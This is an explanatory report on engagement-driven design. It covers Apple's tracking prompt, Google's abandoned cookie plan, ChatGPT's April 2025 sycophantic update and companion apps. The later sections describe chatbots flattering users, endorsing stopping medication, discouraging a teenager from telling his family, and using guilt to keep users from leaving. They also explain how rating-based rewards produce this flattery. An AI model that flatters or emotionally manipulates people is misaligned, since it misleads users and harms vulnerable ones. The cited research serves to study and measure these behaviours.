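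The exercise used only about 20 tweets per person, half of them from the engagement algorithm. A platform could choose from thousands and might find civil posts from the other side that people would welcome. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall. Still, the result is a reason not to equate stated preferences with users' interests, let alone society's.

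Companies have recently been more open about a compromise, in which they predict engagement that happens later and is more deliberate. From April to June 2025, Pinterest tested a ranking that favoured items people were likely to save and return to, with around 12 million users in each group. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports that clicks on saved items when people returned to them rose by 0.95% to 1.42%. Someone who returns to a saved recipe a week later probably found it useful, while an angry comment is weaker evidence that a post was useful. But Pinterest was still measuring the clicks it had trained the ranking to produce.

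## Limits on tracking: Apple's permission prompt and Google's cookie plan

Facebook ranks its feed mainly by what people do on Facebook, but its advertising also uses what they do in other companies' apps and on other websites. In April 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask people's permission before tracking them this way, and most people refuse. Google promised in January 2020 to end similar tracking in Chrome, its web browser, but abandoned the plan in 2025.

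### How advertisers follow a person

Every iPhone has an advertising identifier, a string of letters and numbers that is the same in every app on the phone. Suppose a woman looks at running shoes in a shop's app.

1. The app contains code from an advertising company, which sends the company her identifier and a record of the shoes.
2. That evening she opens a puzzle game with space for an ad, and the game sends the company the same identifier.
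3. The company finds the identifier in its records and shows her the shoes. The shop pays more for this than it would to reach a random player.
4. If she buys them, the shop's app reports the sale with her identifier, and the company counts it as a result of the ad.

Nobody in this chain needs her name.

Websites can do much the same with cookies, small files that a browser stores for a site, for example to keep someone logged in. When a news site shows an ad, the advertising company can also store a cookie, called a third-party cookie because that company doesn't run the site. If the woman then visits a recipe site that works with the same advertising company, her browser sends the cookie back, and the company learns that the same browser visited both sites.

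Apple controls the identifier on iPhones, and Google controls what Chrome does with cookies. Either company can therefore cut off this tracking with a software update.

### What Apple's prompt does

Apple's App Tracking Transparency requires an app that wants to track someone to show a prompt with two options, "Allow" and "Ask App Not to Track". If the user refuses, the app can't read the phone's advertising identifier, according to MacRumors' *Apple Agrees to Make 'App Tracking Transparency' Changes in Germany* (2026). It receives a row of zeros instead. Millions of other phones send the same zeros, so an advertising company can no longer use the identifier to tell that the person playing a puzzle game is the same person who looked at shoes.

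People now have to opt in to tracking. Apple's prompt reaches even those who never open a settings menu, unlike Instagram's Take a Break, and a single refusal is enough.

Apple's change made tracking less reliable but did not eliminate it, because the zeros block only the identifier. An app can still try to recognise a phone by fingerprinting, which means combining details such as its model, language and software version. Apple forbids this, as IAPP's *Apple's ad-tracking changes take effect April 26* (2021) reports, but a rule is easier to evade than a technical block. Konrad Kollnig and colleagues at the University of Oxford compared versions of 1,759 iPhone apps from before and after the change. The newer versions contained about as many tracking tools as the older ones, and nine apps used a workaround to generate a shared identifier of their own.

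### How many people allow tracking

Soon after Apple launched the prompt, reported opt-in rates were between 11% and 15%, according to PPC Land's *Apple faces four month deadline to redesign ATT prompt in Germany* (2026). The analytics company Adjust put the average opt-in rate at 35% in early 2025 and 38% a year later. *Explaining App Tracking Transparency* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the share of American iPhone and iPad users whom advertisers could track fell from 72.6% to 17.9%.

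These figures may not describe the same people. An opt-in rate can count everyone or only those who saw a prompt, and users who have set their phones to refuse all requests never see one. Adjust's average also depends on which apps use its services. The rise to 38% could mean that people have become more willing to be tracked, but apps have also learned to show their own screen before the prompt to persuade users to accept. On any of these measures, most people do not allow tracking.

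The prompt itself seems to have made a large difference in the United States. Before it arrived, 27.4% of users were already untrackable, presumably mostly because they had found the setting that limited ad tracking. Afterwards, 82.1% were. By comparison, hiding like counts by default on Instagram left about a third of users with hidden counts. People seem to care more about avoiding tracking than about not seeing likes, although Apple's wording probably pushed some of them towards refusal.

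### What it cost other companies

In February 2022 Meta's finance chief, Dave Wehner, told investors that Apple's changes would cost the company on the order of $10 billion that year, or about 8% of its 2021 revenue of roughly $118 billion. Meta had earlier hesitated for more than a year over an estimated 1% loss of revenue in Instagram's test of hiding like counts.

The $10 billion in lost revenue is Meta's own forecast, and outsiders can't check it. Meta had also campaigned against the prompt with newspaper advertisements. Its revenue fell by about 1% in 2022, but a strong dollar, a weak advertising market and competition from TikTok also contributed. Revenue has since recovered, and Meta now takes in more in one quarter than it did in half of 2021.

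The prompt may have hurt smaller companies more. A large retailer knows a lot about its existing customers, while a new shop depends on an advertising platform to find the few people who might want its products. According to the University of Hamburg's *Apple's ATT leads to significant revenue losses for SMEs* (2025), the prompt caused significant losses in online retail, especially for small and medium-sized firms. Nils Wernerfelt and colleagues, some of them at Meta, estimated from experiments covering about 70,000 advertisers that losing data from outside Meta's apps would raise the typical cost of winning a customer by roughly a third. A shop that makes $45 from a new customer and spends $40 on ads to win her keeps $5. After a one-third increase, it would spend about $53 and lose about $8.

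The German advertising association ZAW (2026) says that some app publishers lost up to 80% of their revenue. ZAW is a party to the dispute and chose the worst case, which gives little idea of the typical loss.

Critics also suspected that Apple wanted to push apps from advertising towards charging users, because Apple often takes a commission on payments but generally gets no share of an app's ad revenue. There is little evidence of such a shift. PPC Land reports that the economist Reinhold Kesler compared Apple's App Store with Google's over four years and found that the prompt made an app 0.071 percentage points more likely to charge an upfront price, which amounts to about seven more apps in 10,000. Apple may have hoped for a larger shift, but it can't have earned much from these upfront prices.

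### Whether Apple gave itself easier terms

Apple also sells ads, mostly in the App Store, and it doesn't show the tracking prompt for them. It defines tracking as linking data across different companies, whereas its ads use data from its own products. Under this definition, it can truthfully write "Apple does not track its users" in its *Personal Data Use for Personalized User Experiences*. It similarly told the news site TechCrunch that the prompt was "consistent for all developers, including Apple" (Neowin's *Apple continues antitrust battle in Germany over App Tracking Transparency*).

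The distinction is real. A woman who searches for a game in the App Store probably expects Apple to know about the search, but she may not expect a puzzle game's advertisers to know which shoes she looked at. Still, the definition is convenient for a company with hundreds of millions of customers and extensive data about them. A small publisher that wants to compete for advertisers has to get such data elsewhere.

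France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million in March 2025 over its tracking prompt. Autorité de la concurrence's *Decision 25-D-02* (2025) accepted that Apple could protect privacy more strictly than the law required, but found that its method was neither necessary nor proportionate. Permission given through the prompt didn't satisfy European data protection law, so publishers had to show a second consent screen, and users had to agree twice to allow tracking but refuse only once to block it. If 60% of users accepted each screen independently, only 36% would accept both. In practice, people who accept one screen are more likely to accept the other, so the loss would be smaller.

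France's data protection regulator told the authority that a "marginal improvement" to the prompt would let it collect legally valid consent without weakening the protection. This makes Apple's refusal to change it harder to defend. According to the decision, Apple also did not seek advance consent to collect data for its own App Store ads until September 2021, five months after other companies had to start asking.

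Italy's competition authority fined Apple a further €98.6 million in December 2025 (AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority fines Apple over 98 million euro for abuse* (2025)). The authority noted in its decision that Apple could benefit from higher commissions and more advertising revenue, according to GRC Report's *Italy Fines Apple €98.6 Million Over App Tracking Transparency Abuse*. Apple said it would appeal.

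The Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, compared the screen Apple uses for other companies' tracking requests with the one it uses to ask permission to personalise its own ads. The screen for other companies had a warning hand and the word "tracking", while Apple's own used the phrase "personalised advertising" and gave more space to the benefits. Tsai (2026), in *App Tracking Transparency Changes in Germany*, quotes the blogger Nick Heer, who thought the order of the buttons particularly damning. "Ask App Not to Track" came first on the screen for other companies, while "Turn Off Personalised Ads" came last on Apple's own.

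The two screens cover different uses of data, which could justify some differences in design but not moving the refusal button. Apple's designers evidently knew how to steer people, and they encouraged privacy when other companies would lose the data but discouraged it when Apple itself would.

### The prompt in Europe in late 2026

In October 2025 Apple warned that it might have to withdraw App Tracking Transparency in Europe (MacRumors, *Apple Warns App Tracking Transparency Could Be Disabled in Europe*, 2025). Instead, it settled with Germany the following August, without a fine or an admission of fault. In Reuters' *Apple to change app data consent rules, German regulator says*, Apple defended the old prompt as clear and effective, "an opinion shared by the German data protection authorities". The authorities viewed the prompt favourably but didn't consider it necessary under data protection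 law.

The new version arrived with iOS 27.2 on 26 October 2026 (Tsai, 2026, *iOS 27.2 and iPadOS 27.2*). It is the only version that apps may show in Germany, France, Italy, Poland and Romania, and developers elsewhere in the EU can choose it. *5 EU countries lose Apple's standard tracking prompt for a redesigned one* (Rijo, 2026) describes a larger screen requesting permission to "link your app activity with data from other companies". The refusal button now reads "Reject".

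Under the German settlement, publishers can use up to 4,000 characters, or about two pages, to explain why they want the data. They can also combine Apple's prompt with the consent screen that data protection law requires, so that users answer only once. An independent trustee will monitor Apple's compliance for seven years.

In *Kartellamt verpflichtet Apple zu manipulativem Design*, published on the German news site netzpolitik.org, Reuter (2026) accused the German competition authority of forcing Apple to adopt a manipulative design. ZAW (2026), which represents the advertising industry, complained that many companies would still have to show two prompts and that Apple could go on using some data without asking. Andreas Mundt, who heads the authority, said it was "expressly not our aim" to produce as much consent as possible.

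The neutral wording is defensible, and "Reject" is clearer than "Ask App Not to Track", which sounds like a request that an app might decline. Repeated prompting is harder to justify. Apps in the EU can now ask again a year after the last answer, and in Germany they also get one new chance to ask people who refused the old prompt (Rijo, 2026, *Apple's German ATT deal lets apps re-ask users who already said no*). The yearly rule applies whichever answer a person gave, but developers have no reason to ask again once someone has agreed.

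If 62% of users refuse today and one in ten of the remaining refusers gives in each year, only about 30% would still be refusing after seven years, even if nobody had come to like tracking any better. Users can prevent this by turning off all tracking requests in their phone's settings, but few people ever find settings like that.

App Tracking Transparency counts as kept in most of the world. In the five countries it is better described as weakened, mainly because of the repeated requests, although there are no figures yet on how many more people agree to tracking.

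### Google's promise

Firefox began blocking cookies from known trackers by default in 2019, and Apple's Safari began blocking all third-party cookies in March 2020. Google said that abruptly blocking third-party cookies in Chrome would encourage fingerprinting and deprive websites of income, so it would first build replacements, called Privacy Sandbox.

One replacement for third-party cookies, Topics, had Chrome work out a person's interests from her browsing and tell advertisers a few broad ones, such as "fitness". Another, Protected Audience, ran the auction for an ad inside the browser. A shoe shop could still advertise to a woman who had looked at its shoes, but without an advertising company compiling a list of the sites she visited.

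| Date | Google's announcement |
|---|---|
| January 2020 | Chrome will drop third-party cookies within two years |
| June 2021 | Postponed to late 2023 |
| July 2022 | Postponed to the second half of 2024 |
| April 2024 | Postponed to early 2025 |
| July 2024 | Cookies will stay, but Chrome will ask users to choose |
| April 2025 | Chrome will not add a new prompt either |
| October 2025 | Google will retire most Privacy Sandbox tools |

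Google blocked third-party cookies for 1% of Chrome users in January 2024 as a test, but never extended the default block to more users. In October 2026 Chrome still left the decision to users, according to Inferse's *Chrome Introduces New Privacy Settings* (2026), so someone who wants to block the cookies has to look for the setting. KampaignLab's *The Privacy Sandbox and What Replaced It* (2026) reports that no new technology replaced the retired tools, and that advertisers now rely more on companies with data about their own logged-in users. Google is one of the largest of these companies.

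A few pieces of Google's cookie plan survived. *Explaining CHIPS* (Rijo, 2026) describes one, a feature that lets an embedded service, such as a chat window, keep a separate cookie for each site a person visits. The chat window can then remember a customer on a shop's site without recognising her on a recipe site. But the company that sets the cookie has to opt in, and an advertising company that wants to track people won't.

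The plan to remove third-party cookies was dropped, and the setting that remains is at best kept in name.

### Why Google kept the cookies

Advertising revenue is an obvious but imperfect explanation. Most of Google's ads appear next to its own search results, where it can choose them based on what a person has just typed. Ads on other companies' websites brought in about $30 billion in 2024, or 9% of the revenue of its parent company, Alphabet. In Google's own tests that year, publishers using its main ad-selling system lost 34% of their automated ad revenue without third-party cookies, or 20% if they had the Privacy Sandbox instead. A 20% loss on the whole $30 billion would be $6 billion, or 1.7% of Alphabet's revenue. Google passes most of the revenue from these ads on to publishers, so its own loss would have been smaller.

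Publishers and rival advertising companies had more to lose. Criteo, an advertising company that relied heavily on third-party cookies, estimated that publishers' revenue from Chrome would fall by 60% on average with the tools as they stood. Criteo had a strong incentive to produce a high estimate and Google a low one, but even Google's would mean a heavy loss for a newspaper.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority had worried since 2021 that removing the cookies would strengthen Google's position, because advertisers who could no longer track people across the web would spend more on Google's services. In February 2022 Google gave the authority binding promises. It would not design the new tools to favour its own business, and it would wait at least 60 days before removing the cookies so that the authority could intervene. The delay announced in April 2024 was partly to give the authority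 time to review the test results.

Many advertising companies did not adopt the tools Google built to replace cookies, and Google cited low adoption when it retired them. Its repeated postponements help explain the low adoption. Using the tools meant rebuilding advertising systems for technology that might never become compulsory, and companies had little reason to do that while Google kept delaying the removal of cookies.

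These explanations account well for the delays up to July 2024. They are less convincing for April 2025, when Google gave up the prompt. Britain's authority had not forbidden a prompt, and asking users a question doesn't require a working replacement for cookies. Apple had already shown that most people would refuse, which would have hurt publishers nearly as much as a ban on cookies. Google may also have feared more legal trouble. Five days before the announcement, an American judge had ruled that it illegally monopolised parts of the online advertising market, and a prompt that handicapped its competitors would have looked bad in court. This is a plausible guess based on the timing.

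The ruling also suggests that regulators might have had little reason to object if Google hadn't owned both the most popular browser and one of the largest advertising businesses. Rivals' complaints stopped the privacy feature, but those complaints were persuasive because Google makes its money from advertising.

### Whose money pays for privacy

Apple earns most of its revenue from devices and can advertise privacy as a reason to buy them. The tracking prompt cost Apple little, while Meta estimated its own loss at $10 billion. Removing cookies would have cost Google some money, and Google would have faced accusations of profiting from other companies' losses.

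Apple's permission prompt and Google's cookie plan involve different technologies, so comparing how browsers treat cookies is more informative. Apple and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, don't run large advertising networks on other people's websites, and both restricted third-party cookies by default. Google does run such a network, and it didn't restrict them by default. The pattern is similar on phones, where Google's Android software still gives apps an advertising identifier unless the user deletes it. Three companies are too few to prove that advertising interests explain the difference, but it is difficult to explain by technical shortcomings, since users of Apple's Safari browser have managed without third-party cookies for more than six years.

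But Apple also makes money from advertising. Court records show that Google paid it about $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Safari. That money comes from search ads, which mostly don't need third-party cookies or the iPhone's identifier, so Apple could restrict both without putting the payments at risk. Apple has not offered a protection that would reduce search advertising, which would be a better test of its commitment.

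The order of events also mattered. French advertisers asked their competition authority to suspend Apple's prompt before it launched, and the authority declined in March 2021. By the time it fined Apple four years later, hundreds of millions of people were using the feature, and regulators negotiated over its wording. Google announced its plan before carrying it out, promised the industry a replacement and gave a regulator the power to delay the plan. This arguably treated the companies that would lose money more responsibly, but it also gave them five years to object to a protection that Chrome users did not yet expect.

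## Chatbots that flatter users or hold on to them: ChatGPT and Character.AI

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, can't prevent flattery with a simple technical change, the way Apple could enforce much of its tracking rule by replacing an identifier with zeros. A chatbot's manner comes from its training, and training it on replies users like tends to make it agree with them. OpenAI released a version like that in April 2025, although its guidelines discouraged flattery and some testers had doubts. Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, ran into trouble because teenagers grew attached to the characters. It ended open-ended chat for minors in November 2025 and declared bankruptcy less than a year later.

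### What the companies' guidelines ask for

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI writes that the assistant exists "to help the user, not flatter them". In one example, a user wants an opinion on a haiku with the wrong number of syllables. A reply that praises the poem's details breaks the rule unless it also mentions the syllables.

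The rule against flattery is a default that users can override by asking plainly for praise. Developers who build apps on OpenAI's models can also override it. Nobody outside OpenAI can override two related rules, which forbid the model from pursuing revenue for the company or forming a relationship that undermines a user's "capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions". OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the revenue rule more broadly, as a commitment to optimise replies for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site".

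Anthropic, a competitor that makes the chatbot Claude, has a similar document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). It says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friendship does them good. It permits some kinds of reliance, since a person who asks for code may not want to learn programming. But if someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should show that it cares about the person having other support too.

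These documents describe an ethical design pattern well, but both contain a qualification that could excuse a lot. OpenAI rules out only "non-beneficial" time, and Anthropic objects to excessive engagement only where it "isn't in the person's genuine interest". Someone at each company still has to decide which conversations are good for people. Both companies also concede that their models don't always behave as the documents describe.

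### How ratings train a model to flatter

ChatGPT's users can give any reply a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how these ratings are used in training. After a model has learned to write, it goes through reinforcement learning. It writes replies to a prompt, reward signals score them, and software adjusts the model to make replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals cover qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the reply, and OpenAI chooses how much each one counts.

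Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he should spend his savings on a café that serves only soggy cereal. The chatbot could point out that few people want soggy cereal, or it could call the idea brilliant. The scores below are invented.

| | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Score for accuracy and helpfulness | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Score for likely user ratings | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Total if ratings count for 20% | 0.74 | 0.58 |
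| Total if ratings count for 50% | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Training favours the honest reply as long as ratings count for less than about 43% of the total. Above that, it favours the flattering reply, and after many thousands of similar comparisons the model comes to flatter people about their essays and marriages as well, even if nobody at the company wants it to. The arithmetic is much like that of Facebook's feed, but Facebook could only promote angry posts that somebody had written, whereas a chatbot writes the flattery itself.

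A rating also comes too early. The man can give a thumbs-up within seconds, but he won't know whether the advice was good until the café has been open for a few months.

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites a 2023 Anthropic study of this problem that used 266 common misconceptions. In the study, models trained to predict human preferences often scored a well-written reply that agreed with the user's mistake higher than a correct one.

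### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI later concluded that together they weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

The fullest account of what happened next is *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that the company narrowed many candidate versions down to a handful and ran A/B tests on them. Users preferred the replies of the best performer, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back the next day.

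OpenAI also had a team called Model Behavior, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone and gave each new version what the company called a "vibe check". According to one of its members, the team thought HH felt off because it too readily prolonged conversations and validated users in over-the-top language. OpenAI chose to go by the test results rather than the team's judgment.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
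|---|---|
| 24–25 April | OpenAI releases HH to all users |
| 27 April | After complaints, it changes the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery |
| 28 April | It starts restoring the previous version, which takes about a day |
| 2 May | It publishes a detailed explanation and calls the launch "the wrong call" |

Users had quickly posted examples of the flattery. When one jokingly asked about a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Georgetown Law cites reports of a more worrying reply, in which ChatGPT endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication.

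OpenAI's explanation was unusually frank, but it differs from the Times account on one point. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the discussion never became a formal test result. Even then, OpenAI had enough warning to delay the launch by a week or two and investigate.

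OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy at the time, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022 and OpenAI's own Model Spec already discouraged flattery. HH therefore could not fail on sycophancy, however much it flattered people. In A/B testing terms, the company had written down a principle without making it a guardrail metric. Until the summer of 2025, the rule against flattery is best described as kept in name only.

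OpenAI deserves some credit for the rollback. The people who complained were its most vocal users, and the A/B test suggests that many others may have liked HH. OpenAI took only days to withdraw a version that its own metrics favoured, while Instagram took five years to adopt the private accounts its researcher had recommended. Flattery is much easier for outsiders to notice than a ranking weight, and screenshots of it embarrassed OpenAI immediately.

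But the rollback did not remove all the flattery. OpenAI went back to a late-March version, known internally as GG, which chief executive Sam Altman had also called too sycophantic. The company kept that version because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier ones.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. These were the right changes, but three months later Georgetown Law noted that the company had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged an independent check of them.

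### Return visits as a measure of success

When ChatGPT launched in late 2022, OpenAI was mainly a research organisation. Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT, told the Times that measuring how often people used it was controversial at first because colleagues asked why it would matter. By April 2025, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

OpenAI's spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, defended this measure by arguing that people return to ChatGPT because it is useful, which is often true. A return rate is a better measure than time spent, since a good answer can end a conversation quickly. But a woman who comes back for help with her taxes counts the same as a man who comes back every night because only ChatGPT agrees with his theory of physics. HH raised the return rate, and OpenAI could not tell from that number which kind of user it had gained.

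The company already had some evidence that heavy use could be a bad sign. With researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), it had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or lonely people may turn to a chatbot more often. Either explanation is a reason for a company not to treat more use as a success in itself.

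Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. One of the three was Adam Raine, a California teenager who took his own life in April 2025. ChatGPT had sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family, and his parents sued OpenAI in August. Reporters who look for such cases can't establish how common they are, or how many of the people would have become ill anyway. OpenAI's later analysis gives a better idea of the scale. In a sample of conversations, 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, equivalent to about 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users, though the analysis doesn't show what caused the signs.

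Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at OpenAI, said that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In 2020 she tested the company's earlier technology with questions about suicide and eating disorders, and it sometimes gave detailed guidance.

### A safer model and a campaign for the old one

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the nonprofit Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Researchers at MIT also found an improvement, except in replies to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

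Many users disliked the change and called GPT-5 cold. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o completely, but soon restored it for paying subscribers.

In October, Turley announced a "Code Orange" to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. One goal in an accompanying memo was to increase daily users by 5% by year's end. The Times gives no figures for how GPT-5 affected use, so the memo is evidence that managers thought the safer model was less attractive, but not that it had lost users. Competitors were also improving that autumn.

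The same month, Altman said OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could make ChatGPT friendlier again. Users could choose a personality such as "candid" or "quirky". This is a reasonable way to accommodate different tastes, and a friendly chatbot can still give honest advice. But it also lets the users most attracted to flattery choose the personality most likely to flatter them.

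OpenAI also released GPT-5 with a reminder to take a break during long sessions, which users can dismiss with a tap. OpenAI does not seem to have published figures on how many people stop, but the results of TikTok's 60-minute prompt suggest that few do.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). If that figure counts everyone who uses ChatGPT, it understates the model's popularity among people who could choose it, because OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for subscribers, who were a minority of users.

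The remaining users were attached to GPT-4o. More than 21,000 people signed a petition to save it, and one woman told the BBC that she had cried over the loss of her AI husband, Barry (Small, 2026, *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model*). The #keep4o movement called the decision a "calculated breach of trust" in its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026). Some users tried to build their own versions (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). Developers could still use the model through OpenAI's API.

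The protesters had a fair complaint, because they got two weeks' notice before losing something they relied on. Their distress also supports the concern behind the Model Spec's rule on relationships. Several wrongful-death lawsuits named GPT-4o, which gave OpenAI a legal reason to act as well.

OpenAI still considered popularity as well as safety, however. It said that feedback from users who liked GPT-4o's warmth had "directly shaped" the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 (quoted in ITPro). Tests would be needed to show whether this brought back any of the flattery.

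### What the tests can measure

In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, which OpenAI published in March 2026, Guo and Wolfe (2026) wrote 596 short prompts covering the whole Model Spec and had GPT-5 Thinking, one of the company's own models, grade the replies. GPT-4o complied with the guidelines on 72% of the prompts, GPT-5 Instant on 82% and GPT-5.3 Instant on 84%. GPT-5 Thinking, which reasons before it replies, scored 89%, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87%.

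The improvement since GPT-4o is probably real, but these figures don't show whether ChatGPT still flatters people. They combine sycophancy with everything else in the Model Spec, from following instructions to handling dangerous requests. The prompts are also short and simple, while the most serious problems developed in long conversations. Guo and Wolfe acknowledge most of these limits and warn readers not to take the absolute scores too seriously. The grader may also have given higher scores to replies like its own.

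Anthropic measured sycophancy in real conversations where people had asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier judged whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged and praised ideas only as much as they deserved. It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, according to figures Willison (2026) quotes. The share was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality.

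Those last two figures are high for a company whose guidelines reject flattery. In a conversation about relationships, Claude usually has only one person's account, and agreeing with it can look like kindness. Questions about spirituality rarely have answers that can be checked. Anthropic's 9% can't be compared with OpenAI's scores, because Anthropic rated real conversations about personal matters and OpenAI rated prompts it had written itself.

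Researchers outside the companies have found much the same tendency. In *DarkBench* (2025), Kran, Nguyen and colleagues put 660 prompts to models from five companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and looked for six kinds of manipulative behaviour. They found such behaviour in 48% of conversations on average. Sycophancy was the rarest, at 13%. Another kind, "user retention", covered attempts to make the user feel that the chatbot was a friend. Companies have since replaced all the models in the study, so its percentages are out of date.

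*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments, participants discussed a personal conflict with either a flattering or a less flattering chatbot. Those who were flattered became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated the replies as better and were more willing to use the chatbot again, which may give companies an incentive to keep their chatbots flattering.

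If that holds outside the laboratory, an A/B test will tend to favour the chatbot that gives worse advice, as OpenAI's did in April 2025. Over time, people might learn to distrust a chatbot that praises everything, much as they learned to ignore Facebook's worthless notifications. No company has published a test long enough to show whether they do.

### Subscriptions and advertising

When OpenAI released the flattering update, it wanted more users because it had to justify its valuation, which reached $500 billion later that year, and raise billions of dollars for computer chips and data centres. Investors watched the number of users, and some of those users would eventually pay. Advertising can't explain the update, because ChatGPT carried no ads at the time.

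Subscriptions do give a company less reason to prolong conversations than advertising does. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and each message costs the company one cent to answer. The company keeps $17 if she sends 300 messages, but only $5 if she sends 1,500. If another user pays nothing but sees ads that bring in two cents per message, the company keeps $3 from 300 messages and $15 from 1,500.

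But the company also needs subscribers to renew, and emotional attachment is a strong reason to renew. Subscriptions may therefore make dependence more profitable, even though they make endless conversations less so. OpenAI brought back GPT-4o for paying users. An earlier case involved Replika, an app for creating AI friends that once ran on OpenAI's technology. When Replika started charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal thoughts.

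In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (January 2026), OpenAI announced that it would test ads in the United States for adults on the free version and on Go, its cheapest subscription. It promised to keep ads separate from ChatGPT's answers, not to let ads influence those answers, and not to optimise for the time people spend in ChatGPT. Anthropic responded in *Claude is a space to think* (2026) that Claude would stay free of ads, partly because advertising rewards a company for keeping people in conversation. That argument is sound, though Anthropic was promoting its own product.

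OpenAI's promise not to let advertisers influence answers is fairly easy to test, since outsiders can compare replies that come with ads and replies that don't. The promise about time is much harder to check, because a team that must increase the number of daily users can make ChatGPT warmer without setting a target for time. OpenAI would have to publish the metrics it uses to approve new versions before anyone could check.

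### Companion apps that discourage people from leaving

ChatGPT is mainly a tool, though some people treat it as a friend. Companion apps sell friendship, so their companies have more to lose when a user says goodbye.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, examined 1,200 farewells on six popular apps, including Replika and Character.AI. On five of the apps, the chatbots made an emotional appeal to stay in 37% of their replies. Some made the user feel guilty, for example by asking why they were leaving so soon. Others hinted at a secret or a photo that the user would miss, or wrote as though they were physically holding the user back. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, used none of these tactics, so a companion app can work without them.

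The researchers then tested the tactics on about 3,300 American adults. Participants chatted with a companion, said goodbye and received either a neutral farewell or a manipulative one. The most effective tactics increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times, though from a low base, because people normally write very little after saying goodbye. Those who stayed did so mostly out of curiosity or anger, not because they enjoyed the conversation more.

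This would look like a success on a dashboard that counts messages. But participants also found the tactics manipulative, and the more needy or coercive ones made them more inclined to stop using the app. As with Pinterest's notification badges, an early test could greatly overstate the tactics' value to the company. However, the experiment measured only what people said they intended to do, and lonely users already attached to a chatbot may be slower to leave than study participants with no such attachment.

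The study can't establish that anyone designed the farewells to manipulate people. A model can learn such lines from romantic fiction or from training that rewards long conversations. Even then, the company still bears some responsibility, since it can test what its chatbot writes when users say goodbye and correct it.

### Character.AI and the end of open-ended chat for minors

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had spent months talking to one of its characters. Other families sued later. The company added a separate model for teenagers, warnings and parental controls, and in October 2025 it announced that it would ban users under 18 from open-ended chat. Until the ban took effect on 25 November, they could chat for up to two hours a day. Afterwards they could still make videos and stories with the characters.

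This was stricter than anything Meta or TikTok had done voluntarily for teenagers. It removed the product's main feature for them, and they could not override the restriction by entering a passcode or dismissing a notification. The restriction depended on recognising minors, so Character.AI also introduced age checks. No independent figures seem to exist on how many teenagers got past them. Lawsuits and pressure from regulators clearly influenced the decision, but no court is known to have ordered it.

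Character.AI declared bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). There is little evidence that protecting teenagers caused the bankruptcy. The company had put minors at less than 10% of its users, and teenagers are less likely than adults to pay for a subscription. If they brought in 10% of revenue, losing all of them would hurt, but it would not normally bankrupt a healthy company.

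The restriction could have caused larger losses than that. Many minors may have registered as adults, as they did on Instagram, and some adults may have left because they didn't want to prove their age. Teenagers may also have been unusually active or brought their friends to the app. The company has not published figures that would separate these losses from those caused by its other problems.

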